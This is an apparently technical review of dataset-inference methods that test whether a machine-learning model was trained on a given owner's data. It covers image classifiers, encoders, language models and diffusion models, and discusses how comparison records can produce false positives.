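Earlier research suggests that adversarial training can make a model reveal more about its training data. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without adversarial training. Their membership attack classified an image as part of the training set when the probability of its true label was above a threshold. They also searched for a small change that would make each classifier mislabel an image. The search used the same limit on pixel changes as in training for the adversarially trained classifiers, and a limit of 8/255 for the ordinary classifier.

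| Training | Test accuracy | Training images that survived the search | Test images that survived | Membership attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial, up to 2/255 | 93.7% | 99.99% | 82.2% | 64.5% |
| Adversarial, up to 4/255 | 91.2% | 99.9% | 70.0% | 69.4% |
| Adversarial, up to 8/255 | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 74.9% |

Stronger adversarial training caused the classifier to leak more information about its training data. Song and colleagues explain that adversarial training is meant to protect every image but mainly protects the training images. They also removed 60 training images, ten at a time, and retrained the classifiers. The adversarially trained classifier's confidence on the removed images changed more than the ordinary classifier's, so those images had influenced it more.

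The two middle columns are relevant to dataset inference because an image survives the search when no boundary is found within the allowed distance. With a limit of 8/255, 96 per cent of the training images survived, but only 47 per cent of the test images did. Training images therefore still tended to be farther from the boundary than test images. If a dataset owner scored each image only by whether it survived, ten training images and ten test images would typically give a p-value of about 0.005.

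This classifier resembled the CIFAR-10 copy that escaped detection, which was trained with a limit of 10/255 and was 86 per cent accurate. Blind Walk probably missed a signal that a search for the nearest boundary would have found. MinGD runs this search for each wrong label. Song and colleagues' attack was more accurate than the alternatives in all ten classes when it used adversarial examples aimed at each wrong label. An owner without the weights could use the careful label-only search that Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested. It takes about 2,500 queries per record, so a test on ten private and ten comparison records would take about 50,000 queries and cost about 5 dollars at the price they quoted.

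The confidence regressor may also have contributed to the failure. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) applied adversarial training to the owner's own model, again with a limit of 10/255 on CIFAR-10. Dataset inference with Blind Walk recognised the model with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. In that experiment the regressor was trained on the adversarially trained model itself, whereas in the experiment with the disguised copies it was trained on an ordinary one. Adversarial training may have lengthened the walks from both private and comparison photographs, so that a regressor trained on shorter walks gave both groups nearly the same score. If so, the owner could adversarially train a model of its own, train a second regressor on it and repeat the test.

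*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) lists dataset inference as compatible with adversarial training, citing the 2022 result. This is good news for an owner who wants a model that is both robust and identifiable, but it doesn't mean that the test will recognise a copier's adversarially trained model. To find out, someone would have to test the disguised copies with MinGD and with a regressor trained on a robust model, and run the same tests on robust independent models.

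A test that finds no signal is weak evidence that a training method has removed it. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) found that existing defences against membership inference were less effective against better attacks than their developers had reported. But the signal can become very small when a model fits its training data poorly. Song and colleagues trained a classifier of clothing images with a method that guarantees resistance to small changes in the image. It correctly labelled only 75.1 per cent of its training images and 74.3 per cent of the test images, and their attacks were right less than 51 per cent of the time. An ordinary classifier reached 92.2 per cent on the test images, so a copier who hid the signal this way would lose about 18 percentage points of accuracy.

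### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Suppose that two datasets *D* and *D′* differ in one record, and *Q* is any set of possible models. A training method *A* is differentially private if

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *Q*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *Q*] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails. The most common method, DP-SGD, caps the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise during training.

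Maini and colleagues conjectured that differential privacy would not stop dataset inference at practical settings. They argued that because the test pools evidence from many records, a developer would need a smaller ε to defeat it than to defeat membership inference. Even the settings that protect single records sharply reduce accuracy.

Group privacy makes the first part of this argument precise. If two datasets differ in *k* records, *k* single-record changes turn one into the other. With δ = 0, each change multiplies the probability of any given output by at most *e*^ε, so *k* changes multiply it by at most *e*^(*k*ε).

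To apply this to dataset inference, let *Q* be the set of models that the test flags. If the private and comparison records are exchangeable, a model trained without the tested photographs is in *Q* with probability at most α. Adding *k* tested photographs to the training data can raise that probability to at most *e*^(*k*ε) × α. The table gives the resulting limit on the detection probability for α = 0.01.

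| ε | 1 record tested | 10 records | 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 2.7% | No limit |
| 1 | 2.7% | No limit | No limit |
| 3 | 20% | No limit | No limit |

With ε = 1, a test on one record would detect the copy at most 2.7 per cent of the time, but the guarantee sets no limit on detection when the test uses five or more records. To keep the chance of detection below 10 per cent when the owner tests 50 records, the copier would need an ε of about 0.046. When δ is above zero, as it is for DP-SGD, its contribution also grows with the number of records tested, which weakens the limit further.

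It would be hard to train a useful image classifier with such a small ε. On CIFAR-10, Szyller and Asokan reached only 38 per cent accuracy with ε = 3, compared with 92 per cent without differential privacy. Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed an ε above 100 to match the accuracy of their unprotected classifiers, and an ε that large makes the formal guarantee almost meaningless. Starting from a model already trained on other data considerably reduced the loss of accuracy.

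The test may fail even when privacy is not guaranteed, because the limit covers the worst case and DP-SGD may hide a typical record much better than the guarantee requires. Suppose that the best attack on a private model is 51 per cent accurate at telling whether a single record was used in training. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an owner would need about 10,000 of their own records and 10,000 unseen ones to get a p-value below 0.01 nine times out of ten. A test with 50 records could therefore fail even if the conjecture is right about the guarantee.

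### Tests on differentially private models

Szyller and Asokan trained the owner's model with DP-SGD at ε = 3 on CIFAR-10 and on two simpler collections, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and repeated each experiment ten times. Dataset inference gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰ on all three collections. By contrast, a watermark almost disappeared on CIFAR-10, where the share of odd inputs that got the prearranged answer fell from 97 to 12 per cent.

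This agrees with the conjecture, but the CIFAR-10 result is surprisingly strong. A classifier that labels only 38 per cent of the test images correctly has probably not learned much about individual training images, so something other than training may have separated the two groups. Szyller and Asokan warn that the test flagged independent models trained on similar data. Testing an independent model trained with DP-SGD would show how much of the result came from such false positives. The published p-values also don't show whether DP-SGD weakened the signal, because the results with and without it are all reported as "below 10⁻³⁰".

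As with adversarial training, these experiments applied the protection to the owner's model and trained the regressor using that same model. If a copier trained privately on a stolen dataset, the copier's model would instead be tested with a regressor trained using the owner's ordinary model. A copier could try this on MNIST with little loss of accuracy, since the private model still reached 98 per cent.

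## Encoders, language models and image generators

A prediction margin needs a decision boundary, which many models don't have. An encoder produces a list of numbers, a language model produces text and an image generator produces an image. Researchers have adapted dataset inference to all three by replacing the margin with other signs of training. Most of the new methods still pool scores over many records and compare them with scores for unseen records in a single significance test.

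### Encoders

An encoder turns an image into a representation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that other programs can use to search or classify images. Developers often train encoders, without labels, to produce similar representations for two altered versions of the same photograph. Companies sell access to encoders over the web, so someone can copy one by querying it, as with a classifier.

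Encoders trained this way overfit less than classifiers, so simple comparisons of loss or distance between training and unseen images don't reveal a copy. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, look instead at where the representations lie as a group. In the owner's encoder and its copies, training images should occupy slightly different regions from unseen ones. In an independent encoder, the two groups should overlap. The test has four steps:

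1. A neutral arbitrator splits the owner's training photographs into two parts.
2. The arbitrator runs the first part through the suspect encoder and fits a Gaussian mixture to the representations.
3. The arbitrator runs the second part and a set of unseen photographs through the same encoder, and computes how likely each representation is under the mixture.
4. A t-test checks whether the second part has a higher average log-likelihood than the unseen photographs.

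A Gaussian mixture describes a cloud of points as a weighted sum of bell curves in many dimensions:

*p*(*h*) = *π*₁*N*(*h*; *μ*₁, Σ₁) + … + *π*ₖ*N*(*h*; *μ*ₖ, Σₖ)

Here *h* is a representation, and each *N* is a bell curve with centre *μ*, shape Σ and weight *π*. Dziedzic and colleagues used 10 curves for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 50 for ImageNet. The null hypothesis is *u*ₚ ≤ *u*ₙ, where *u*ₚ is the average of log *p*(*h*) over the second part and *u*ₙ is the average over the unseen photographs. The arbitrator rejects it when the p-value is below 0.05. The split matters because a mixture describes the points it was fitted to better than others, so testing on those points would make every encoder look stolen.

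The p-values in the table are averages over three runs. The copier made four copies of each owner's encoder, using a different set of query images for each copy.

| Encoder tested | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's encoder | 10⁻⁸¹ | 10⁻¹²⁵ | 10⁻¹³ |
| Easiest copy to detect | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.00003 |
| Hardest copy to detect | 0.040 | 0.0098 | 0.0003 |
| Two independent encoders | 0.37 and 0.30 | 0.62 and 0.48 | 0.075 and 0.54 |

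Every verdict was correct, but some were close. With α = 0.01, the test would have been inconclusive for two of the four CIFAR-10 copies. The independent encoders were trained on data quite different from the owner's, such as house numbers when the owner's data was ImageNet, so the experiment did not include an independent encoder trained on similar photographs.

The signal in a copy is much weaker than in a classifier. The paper's effect sizes roughly match the *t* values implied by its p-values, and the value for the CIFAR-10 copy that is easiest to detect is 5.09. If the test used all 25,000 remaining training images and all 10,000 test images, the gap between them was about 0.06 standard deviations. An owner would then need about 7,000 images of each kind to get a p-value below 0.01 nine times out of ten.

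The 2021 regressor learned its pattern on the owner's model and relied on that pattern carrying over to other models. The arbitrator fits the mixture to the suspect encoder's own output, which removes this reliance and makes theft harder to disguise. A copier can shuffle the order of the numbers in every representation without making the representations less useful. For one copy of the SVHN encoder, shuffling reduced a direct measure of similarity to the original from 0.69 to 0.003, but raised the p-value only from 0.0002 to 0.0007.

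Copies made with few queries can escape detection, but they perform poorly. When the copier sent 10,000 house-number images to the ImageNet encoder, the p-value was 0.08. A simple classifier built on that copy labelled 60.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 90.3 per cent for one built on the original encoder. With 250,000 queries, the accuracy rose to 77.1 per cent and the p-value fell to 0.0003. More queries did not always lower the p-value. For copies made with CIFAR-10 images, the reported p-value was about 10⁻²⁰ at 10,000 queries and 0.09 at 30,000.

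For SVHN, Dziedzic and colleagues merged the benchmark's training and test images and randomly re-split them, because the original two sets come from different distributions. This is a reason to discount the 2021 SVHN results, which used the original test images for comparison.

### Language models that reveal probabilities

A language model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Its loss on a text of *N* tokens is

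−(1/*N*) × [log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log *p*(*x*ₙ | all earlier tokens)]

Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the loss can be used in place of a classifier's margin. The simplest membership attack labels a text as training data if its loss is below a threshold.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, found that such attacks do little better than guessing. They used Pythia, a family of language models trained on the Pile, a public collection with subsets ranging from Wikipedia to patents. Each subset is divided into training texts and unseen validation texts. One well-known attack, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens in a text. On a benchmark that compares older Wikipedia articles with newer ones, it ranked a training text above an unseen one about 70 per cent of the time. On the Pile's training and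 validation articles from Wikipedia, the rate was close to 50 per cent, so on the benchmark the attack had mostly detected the age of the articles.

Single scores do poorly partly because a large model typically processes each text once among trillions of tokens, which leaves only a faint trace. A predictable text, such as a standard legal notice, also has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. No score works for every kind of text. One family of scores measures how much the loss changes after adding typing errors or swapping in synonyms. The version in the paper's main comparison had a success rate of 0.70 on philosophy papers and 0.32 on medical abstracts, where 0.5 is chance.

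The method therefore combines 52 scores and learns which ones matter for the texts in question:

1. The owner supplies texts that the developer may have used, along with comparison texts that the developer cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts.
2. An arbiter computes the 52 scores for every text on the suspect model.
3. Using some of the texts of both kinds, the arbiter fits a linear regression that gives each score a weight, aiming for 0 on the suspected texts and 1 on the comparison texts.
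4. The arbiter applies the weights to the remaining texts, removes outliers and runs a one-sided t-test.
5. The arbiter repeats steps 3 and 4 with ten random divisions of the texts and combines the p-values.

The scores include the loss and averages over the most or least probable tokens. Other scores compare the suspect model's loss with a smaller model's, or with the size of the text after ordinary file compression. The arbiter needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to the tokens of a text, but not its weights.

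An author usually has no language model of their own, so the regression has to learn from the suspect model's responses. It needs different texts from the t-test, because a regression on 52 unrelated scores would find some combination that separated the two groups of texts by chance, even if they did not differ at all. A t-test on the same texts would then give a *t* of about √52, or 7.2, and a p-value around 10⁻¹². Using more texts would not help. Many of the 52 scores overlap, which would make the error smaller, but the test would still flag nearly every independent model.

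With 1,000 texts of each kind, the p-value on the largest model, Pythia-12B, was below 0.001 for 19 of the 20 subsets and 0.01 for the other (PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers). At the α of 0.1 that Maini, Jia and colleagues set, about 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets, and 1,000 were enough for all of them. The test worked better on larger models and on models whose training data contained duplicates.

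The rule for combining the ten p-values is much stricter than the harmonic mean in the 2021 method:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₁₀)

The combined p-value is never smaller than the largest of the ten, so a low p-value from one division cannot produce a positive verdict on its own. Ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, just below the threshold.

To look for false positives, Maini, Jia and colleagues split each subset's validation texts into two groups of 500 and treated one group as the suspected texts. The lowest combined p-value was 0.58. They had tried six ways of cleaning the scores, and across all 120 tests, four p-values fell below 0.1, none of them from the method they chose.

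Two random halves of the same validation set are exchangeable by construction, so a valid procedure should pass this check. The check cannot show whether the Pile's training texts differ from its validation texts for reasons other than training, and the success rate of 0.32 on medical abstracts suggests that some do. If a score makes training texts look less familiar than unseen ones, training should not be the cause, but the regression can reverse the score's sign and count the difference as evidence of training. A stronger control would run the same comparison of training and validation texts on a language model never trained on the Pile.

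Some results are also strong enough to call for caution. Many p-values were 10⁻³⁰ or lower. With 1,000 texts of each kind, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ requires a combined score that ranks a training text above an unseen one about 64 per cent of the time, but most single scores did so close to 50 per cent of the time.

### Comparing completions before and after fine-tuning

Many commercial services return only text. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* presents CatShift, a test for services that also let customers fine-tune the model. The owner cuts each document in half, using the first half as a prompt and the second as the correct completion. The test then goes as follows:

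1. The owner divides the documents into a fine-tuning part and a test part.
2. The owner gives the model the prompts from the test part and records its completions.
3. The owner fine-tunes the model on the fine-tuning part, then records new completions for the same test prompts.
4. For each prompt, a separate program measures how similar the old and new completions are in meaning.
5. The owner computes the same similarities for documents that the model has never seen.
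6. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets of similarities, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

The test assumes that fine-tuning changes a model's outputs more when the model has already trained on the dataset, although a model might be expected to change less on text it has already learned. *Hey, That's My Data!* argues that fine-tuning reactivates old knowledge, and that outputs around memorised texts are more sensitive to changes in the weights. It approximates the change in the output probabilities as ½Δ*θ*ᵀ*F*Δ*θ*, where Δ*θ* is the change in the weights and *F* measures how sensitive the outputs are to it. The argument requires *F* to be larger where the model is confident.

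That step is doubtful. For a choice between two tokens, the output layer contributes a factor of *p*(1 − *p*) to *F*. This factor is largest at *p* = 0.5 and shrinks as the model becomes more confident. For the step to hold, greater sensitivity in the earlier layers would have to outweigh this decrease. The case for CatShift therefore depends on its experiments.

These experiments used 22 subsets of the Pile, with 600 documents for fine-tuning and 1,000 of each kind for the comparison. The table shows the share of training datasets detected when the threshold allows 5 per cent false positives.

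| Model | CatShift | 52-score method |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 95% | 59% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 96% | 69% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 82% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 96% | 77% |

A real owner could not set this threshold, because doing so requires knowing which datasets the model trained on. With the fixed threshold of 0.1, CatShift missed 7 of the 22 training datasets (32 per cent) on Pythia-410M. Across the four models, it wrongly flagged 2 of 88 unseen datasets, one on each of the two smaller GPT-Neo models. The arXiv subset was particularly hard to detect, perhaps because its papers cover so many fields that they share little in style.

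The published version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is two-sided, so it would also flag a dataset whose completions changed less than those of the unseen documents, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

On OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the p-value was 0.00006 for books believed to be in the training data and 0.71 for other books. The procedure can therefore run on a commercial service, for about $156 per dataset, but two results are too few to establish an error rate. A provider could try to hide the signal by adding noise to the model's outputs. On Pythia-410M, the p-value rose above 0.1 only when the noise more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

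### Comparing the suspect with reference models

The method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) requires only ordinary answers from the suspect model. It applies to question-and-answer datasets, which developers use to fine-tune language models into assistants. Training on such a dataset can make a model repeat some of the answers almost word for word.

Counting close matches is not enough, because some questions have only one natural answer. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a dataset of 15,011 records and checked 9,157 of them in four categories. After fine-tuning, 1,490 of the model's answers closely matched those in the dataset, but 620 had already done so before. Their method therefore uses other models to show what answers look like with and without training on the dataset:

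1. The arbiter chooses five open models that did not train on the dataset, and fine-tunes a version of each on it.
2. The arbiter keeps only the questions for which fine-tuning moved all five models' answers much closer to the dataset's answer, by at least 0.3 on a similarity scale.
3. The arbiter puts each remaining question to the suspect model three times.
4. A question counts as positive if the suspect's answer is closer to the fine-tuned version's answer than to the original version's, by the same margin, for all five pairs. Otherwise it counts as negative.
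5. If positive questions outnumber negative ones, the verdict is that the suspect trained on the dataset.

The method needs no comparison records, but it also has no significance test. A majority vote has no significance level α, so only experiments can show how often the method flags a model that was not trained on the data. When Zhou and colleagues used all the questions instead of a selection, the method detected none of the models that had trained on the data, because most answers hardly change.

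They tested four public datasets. For each, they collected 10 published models that had trained on it and 20 that had not, and fine-tuned another 10 on it. All 160 verdicts were correct.

In a harder experiment, Zhou and colleagues imitated an honest competitor with similar data. For each dataset, they treated one half as the owner's and fine-tuned 25 models on the other. The method wrongly flagged 5 of the 100 models, two for the SlimOrca dataset and three for OpenHermes. Using more reference models with more varied architectures corrected three of the five errors. But requiring agreement among so many models often left fewer than 50 questions, so a few chance answers could reverse the result.

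The method can also miss models that used only part of a dataset. When the developer trained on a random half of the data, the method missed 3 of 10 models on each of those two datasets. Having another language model rephrase every answer did not help the developer avoid detection, because the similarity measure compares meaning rather than exact wording.

All the suspect models in these experiments were fine-tuned on the dataset, usually near the end of training. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the test would work for a book or news archive that a developer mixed into trillions of tokens at the start of training.

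### Image generators

Most research on image generators concerns diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. During training, the developer mixes an image *x* with random noise *ε*:

*x*ₜ = √*α*ₜ · *x* + √(1 − *α*ₜ) · *ε*

The number *α*ₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the step *t* increases, so later steps contain more noise. The model *f* receives *x*ₜ and *t* and predicts the noise *ε*. Its loss is the squared error ‖*ε* − *f*(*x*ₜ, *t*)‖². To create a picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time.

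A model should predict the noise in its training images slightly better than in others. The difference is clearest at a noise level of about *t* = 100 on a scale of 1,000. With much less noise, the task is easy for any image, and with much more, little of the image remains. But in *CDI*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2025) found the difference too small to identify single images in large models. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, four existing attacks detected on average between 1.0 and 2.2 per cent of the training images.

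CDI (copyrighted data identification) follows the same plan as the 52-score method. The owner provides published images and a matching set of unpublished ones. A logistic regression learns to combine several scores per image, and a one-sided t-test with α = 0.01 compares the results for the two sets. CDI divides the images into five parts and scores each part with a regression trained on the other four, so the test can use every image without any being scored by a regression that was trained on it.

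CDI adds three scores to the existing attacks. The first computes the loss at ten noise levels. The second finds the 20 per cent of values in the noisy image that most affect the loss, replaces them with fresh noise and measures how well the model restores them. The third, which is the closest to the prediction margin, searches for a change to the noisy image that makes the model's prediction as accurate as possible, then records the size of the change and the remaining error.

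The table shows how many published images the owner needed for a p-value below 0.01. The owner also needed an equal number of unpublished images. LDM, U-ViT and DiT are types of diffusion model, and the numbers after them give the image width in pixels.

| Model | Existing scores only | All scores |
|---|---|---|
| LDM, 256 | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| U-ViT, 256 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| DiT, 256 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
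| U-ViT, 512 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| DiT, 512 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| U-ViT, 256, no label or text input | 400 | 300 |
| U-ViT, 256, from text | 200 | 200 |
| Deeper U-ViT, 256, from text | 70 | 70 |

The new scores made a large difference for three models, a small one for the U-ViT without label or text input, and none for the other four. The size of the training set seems to matter more. The first five models were trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, and the two that take text input were trained on 80,000 images from the COCO collection. The test needed 15 times as many images for the 256-pixel U-ViT trained on ImageNet as for the one trained on COCO, which is 16 times smaller. This is close to the linear theory's prediction that the number of records needed grows in proportion to the training set, although the two models also differ in other ways.

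Averaging the scores was also important. Dubiński and colleagues tried replacing the t-test with the highest single score in each set of 1,000 images. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the highest score detected at most 33 per cent of the training sets. The t-test detected between 25 and 100 per cent, depending on the model, and did better on all eight models.

When both groups contained only unseen images, the average p-value was about 0.4. As with the language models, this check compares two samples from the same unseen set, so it cannot detect other differences between a benchmark's training and test images. The average also doesn't show how many individual tests fell below 0.01.

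Two of CDI's new scores need gradients, and therefore access to the model's weights. The owner can do without those scores by using about a third more images, but still needs the model's noise predictions for chosen images at chosen noise levels. A public service that returns only finished pictures doesn't provide these predictions, so CDI assumes a court-appointed arbitrator with better access.

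*Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) later applied the same approach to models that build an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) extended it to audio, and measured how much a model leaks by the smallest number of samples that gives a significant result.

A developer may have used only some of an owner's images. CDI could still flag some models when more than half of the tested images were not in the training data, but it does not estimate the share that was. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, treat the scores of the owner's images as a mixture:

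*p*(*s*) = *π* · *p*ₘ(*s*) + (1 − *π*) · *p*ₙ(*s*)

Here *p*ₘ is the distribution of scores for images used in training, *p*ₙ is the distribution for unused images and *π* is the share of the owner's images used in training. The method estimates *p*ₙ from synthetic images and then finds the *π* that best fits the scores of the owner's images. On RAR-XXL, an image generator with 1.5 billion parameters, the estimates of *π* were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and a test with 1,000 images took 42.5 minutes on one A100 processor. However, Łapacz and colleagues did not test a case where the developer had used none of the images, so they did not measure how often the method would wrongly indicate that an honest developer had used some.

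### How the methods compare

The record counts below are not strictly comparable, because some are the smallest numbers that gave a significant result and others are the numbers used. The significance thresholds also vary, from 0.01 to 0.1.

| Model type | Score for each record | Access needed | Owner's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (2021 method) | Distance to the decision boundary | Predicted labels | 10 to 60 |
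| Encoder (Dziedzic and colleagues) | Log-likelihood under a Gaussian mixture | Representations | 50,000 used for CIFAR-10, 200,000 for ImageNet |
| Language model (Maini, Jia and colleagues) | Weighted sum of 52 membership scores | Token probabilities | About 100 for most subsets, up to 1,000 for others, plus texts for learning the weights |
| Language model (CatShift) | Similarity of completions before and after fine-tuning | Generated text and a fine-tuning service | 1,600 used |
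| Language model (Zhou and colleagues) | Similarity to reference models' answers | Generated text | Whole dataset, or a sample of 50,000 |
| Diffusion model (CDI) | Weighted sum of noise-prediction scores | Noise predictions and, for two scores, weights | 70 to 6,000 |

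## Finding a fair set of comparison records

Most of these methods need comparison records that the suspect model has not seen. Researchers can take them from the held-out part of a benchmark that was split at random before training. An author who has published everything has no such records, and anything they write now will be newer than the disputed texts and probably about different things.

### When the comparison texts are newer

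Suppose a columnist wants to know whether a developer trained a language model on columns from 2015 to 2021. The model's training data ends in 2022. The columnist has no unpublished columns from those years, so the comparison texts are columns from 2025, which the model cannot have seen. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

Suppose also that the developer never used any of the columns. Author, length and style are the same in both groups, but a typical 2025 column of 800 tokens contains ten tokens that name people, products or events from after 2022. If the model gives each of these a probability about 3,000 times lower than it would give a familiar name, each adds 8 to the column's total loss. The average loss per token rises by 10 × 8 / 800 = 0.1, say from 3.0 to 3.1. With a standard deviation of 0.25 in each group, a one-sided t-test gives these typical results:

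| Columns of each kind | *t* | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 2.83 | 0.003 |
| 400 | 5.66 | 0.00000001 |

With 100 columns of each kind, the test wrongly indicates that the model was trained on the old ones. The calculation is correct, and the model does predict the old columns better, but only because the new ones are about things it had no chance to learn.

### Tests that never query the model

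An auditor can check for this problem by trying to tell the two groups apart without using the suspect model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried this in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* on eight collections that researchers had assembled to evaluate membership attacks. Their "blind" classifiers used only the text, yet on every collection they beat the best published attack, which had access to a model.

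In the table, the ranking rate is how often a method scores a training text above an unseen one, and random guessing would score 50 per cent. The other figures are the share of training texts that each method detects at the stated false positive rate.

| Collection | Measure | Best attack on a model | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events before 2017 and after 2023) | Detected at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
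| BookMIA (older books and books from 2023) | Ranking rate | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal Wiki | Ranking rate | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Temporal arXiv | Ranking rate | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| arXiv, all earlier papers and one later month | Detected at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, two consecutive months | Detected at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Detected at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Detected at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

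The classifiers were crude. On WikiMIA, one checked whether the latest date in a text fell before 2023 and detected 52.3 per cent of the training texts. Another, based on word counts, detected nearly all of them. For the arXiv papers, one classifier labelled a paper as training data if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, and it produced no false positives.

Matching the dates more closely did not fully solve the problem. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than papers from February to contain "GPT-4", which came out in March, or a formatting command for a conference with a March deadline. The Gutenberg collection contained only books from 1850 to 1910, but the website changed the links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html" between the dates when the two groups were collected. Even without the prefaces, a classifier detected 16.6 per cent of the training books at a 1 per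 cent false positive rate.

The attacks may still have detected some memorisation, but good results on these collections are not evidence of it. Pooling scores across texts makes the problem worse for dataset inference. If a score separated two groups as well as the blind classifier did on Temporal arXiv, about 28 texts from each group would produce a p-value below 0.01 nine times out of ten, whether or not the model had trained on any of them.

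### Texts that the owner held back

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that membership attacks cannot prove training, even with better comparison texts. They define the false positive rate over training runs, as the share of runs without the disputed text in which the test would still flag it. Comparison texts only show how one trained model responds to other texts. Suppose that half of all runs without the disputed text would happen to give it a low loss, while comparison texts always get a high one. A test that flags low losses would have a false positive rate of 50 per cent, but it would flag none of the comparison texts, so the auditor would estimate the rate at zero.

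Averaging over many records reduces this kind of bad luck if it affects each record independently. It does not help if something affects all of the owner's records together, which can happen with the usual sources of comparison texts.

One proposal is to compare texts from just before the model's training data ends with texts from just after. This can work only for sources that publish steadily, and the developer's stated end date may be wrong. The developer may also have collected one source much earlier than the rest. If it downloaded arXiv in 2022 and finished collecting other data in February 2023, the training data would contain no arXiv papers from that February, and the test would not detect that the model was trained on thousands of older ones.

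Maini, Jia and colleagues suggested using unpublished drafts as the comparison records in their language-model test. But a finished article is usually more polished than its drafts, so a model may predict it better without having trained on it. Publishing a text also leads other people to write about it. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have published "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data, the model would still predict the real text better than the Leo Osborne version, because it trained on encyclopedia pages, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require rewriting all of those pages and training the model again.

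This objection is strongest for famous works. It is weaker for material such as a company's customer-service records, which are rarely quoted or discussed on the web. It also matters less to an owner who only wants to know whether information from the books reached the model, because getting it through fan sites may count. Rezaei and Liu describe how a developer could use the same weakness in court, by showing the judge that the auditor's attack also flags unseen records that resemble the training records.

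### Synthetic comparison texts

Even when the comparison records are chosen at random from one author's work, the test can give a false positive. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger, shuffled them and fine-tuned a Pythia model on 450 of them. They then ran the 2024 language-model test on posts the model had not trained on, using other unseen posts for comparison. The test wrongly flagged the unused posts as training data in all five versions of the experiment, with a p-value of 0.002 for five snippets per post and below 0.001 for ten or more.

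Zhao and colleagues blame small differences in topic between the groups. Random selection leaves such differences, but a valid test allows for them. A more specific explanation is that snippets from the same post are not independent. If their scores had a correlation of 0.1, 25 snippets from one post would carry about as much information as seven independent ones, and a test designed to wrongly flag 5 per cent of models that were not trained on the data would flag about 19 per cent of them. Testing whole posts instead of snippets would avoid this error.

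Their remedy is to generate comparison texts from the author's own published work:

1. The arbiter cuts the texts into sequences of at most 64 tokens, shuffles them and divides them into two parts.
2. The arbiter fine-tunes a language model, the generator, on one part.
3. The arbiter cuts each sequence in the other part in two, and the generator writes a new ending for each beginning.
4. The real endings become the suspect texts, and the generated endings become the comparison texts.

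Generated endings worked much better than GPT-4 paraphrases, which overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". A small classifier distinguished the paraphrases from real text with a ranking rate of 99.0 per cent, compared with 52.2 per cent for the generated endings.

To correct for the remaining difference, the arbiter trains two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. One sees only the text. The other also receives membership scores from the suspect model. Writing *c* for a classifier's estimated probability that an ending is generated, the null hypothesis is

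E[*c*_both(generated) − *c*_both(real)] ≤ E[*c*_text(generated) − *c*_text(real)]

If the membership scores improve the classification by more than chance would explain, the arbiter concludes that the suspect model trained on the real texts. The procedure also requires every membership score to count in the direction that training would shift it. Generated text is often simpler than human writing and has a lower loss, so without this constraint the classifier could treat the difference in loss as evidence of training.

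The p-value was 0.01 for the blog posts in the training data and 0.13 for the others. On 16 subsets of the Pile, a threshold of 0.05 gave the correct verdict for all 32 sets, 16 seen in training and 16 unseen. But four of the unseen sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the threshold of 0.1 from the 2024 test would have wrongly flagged them as training data.

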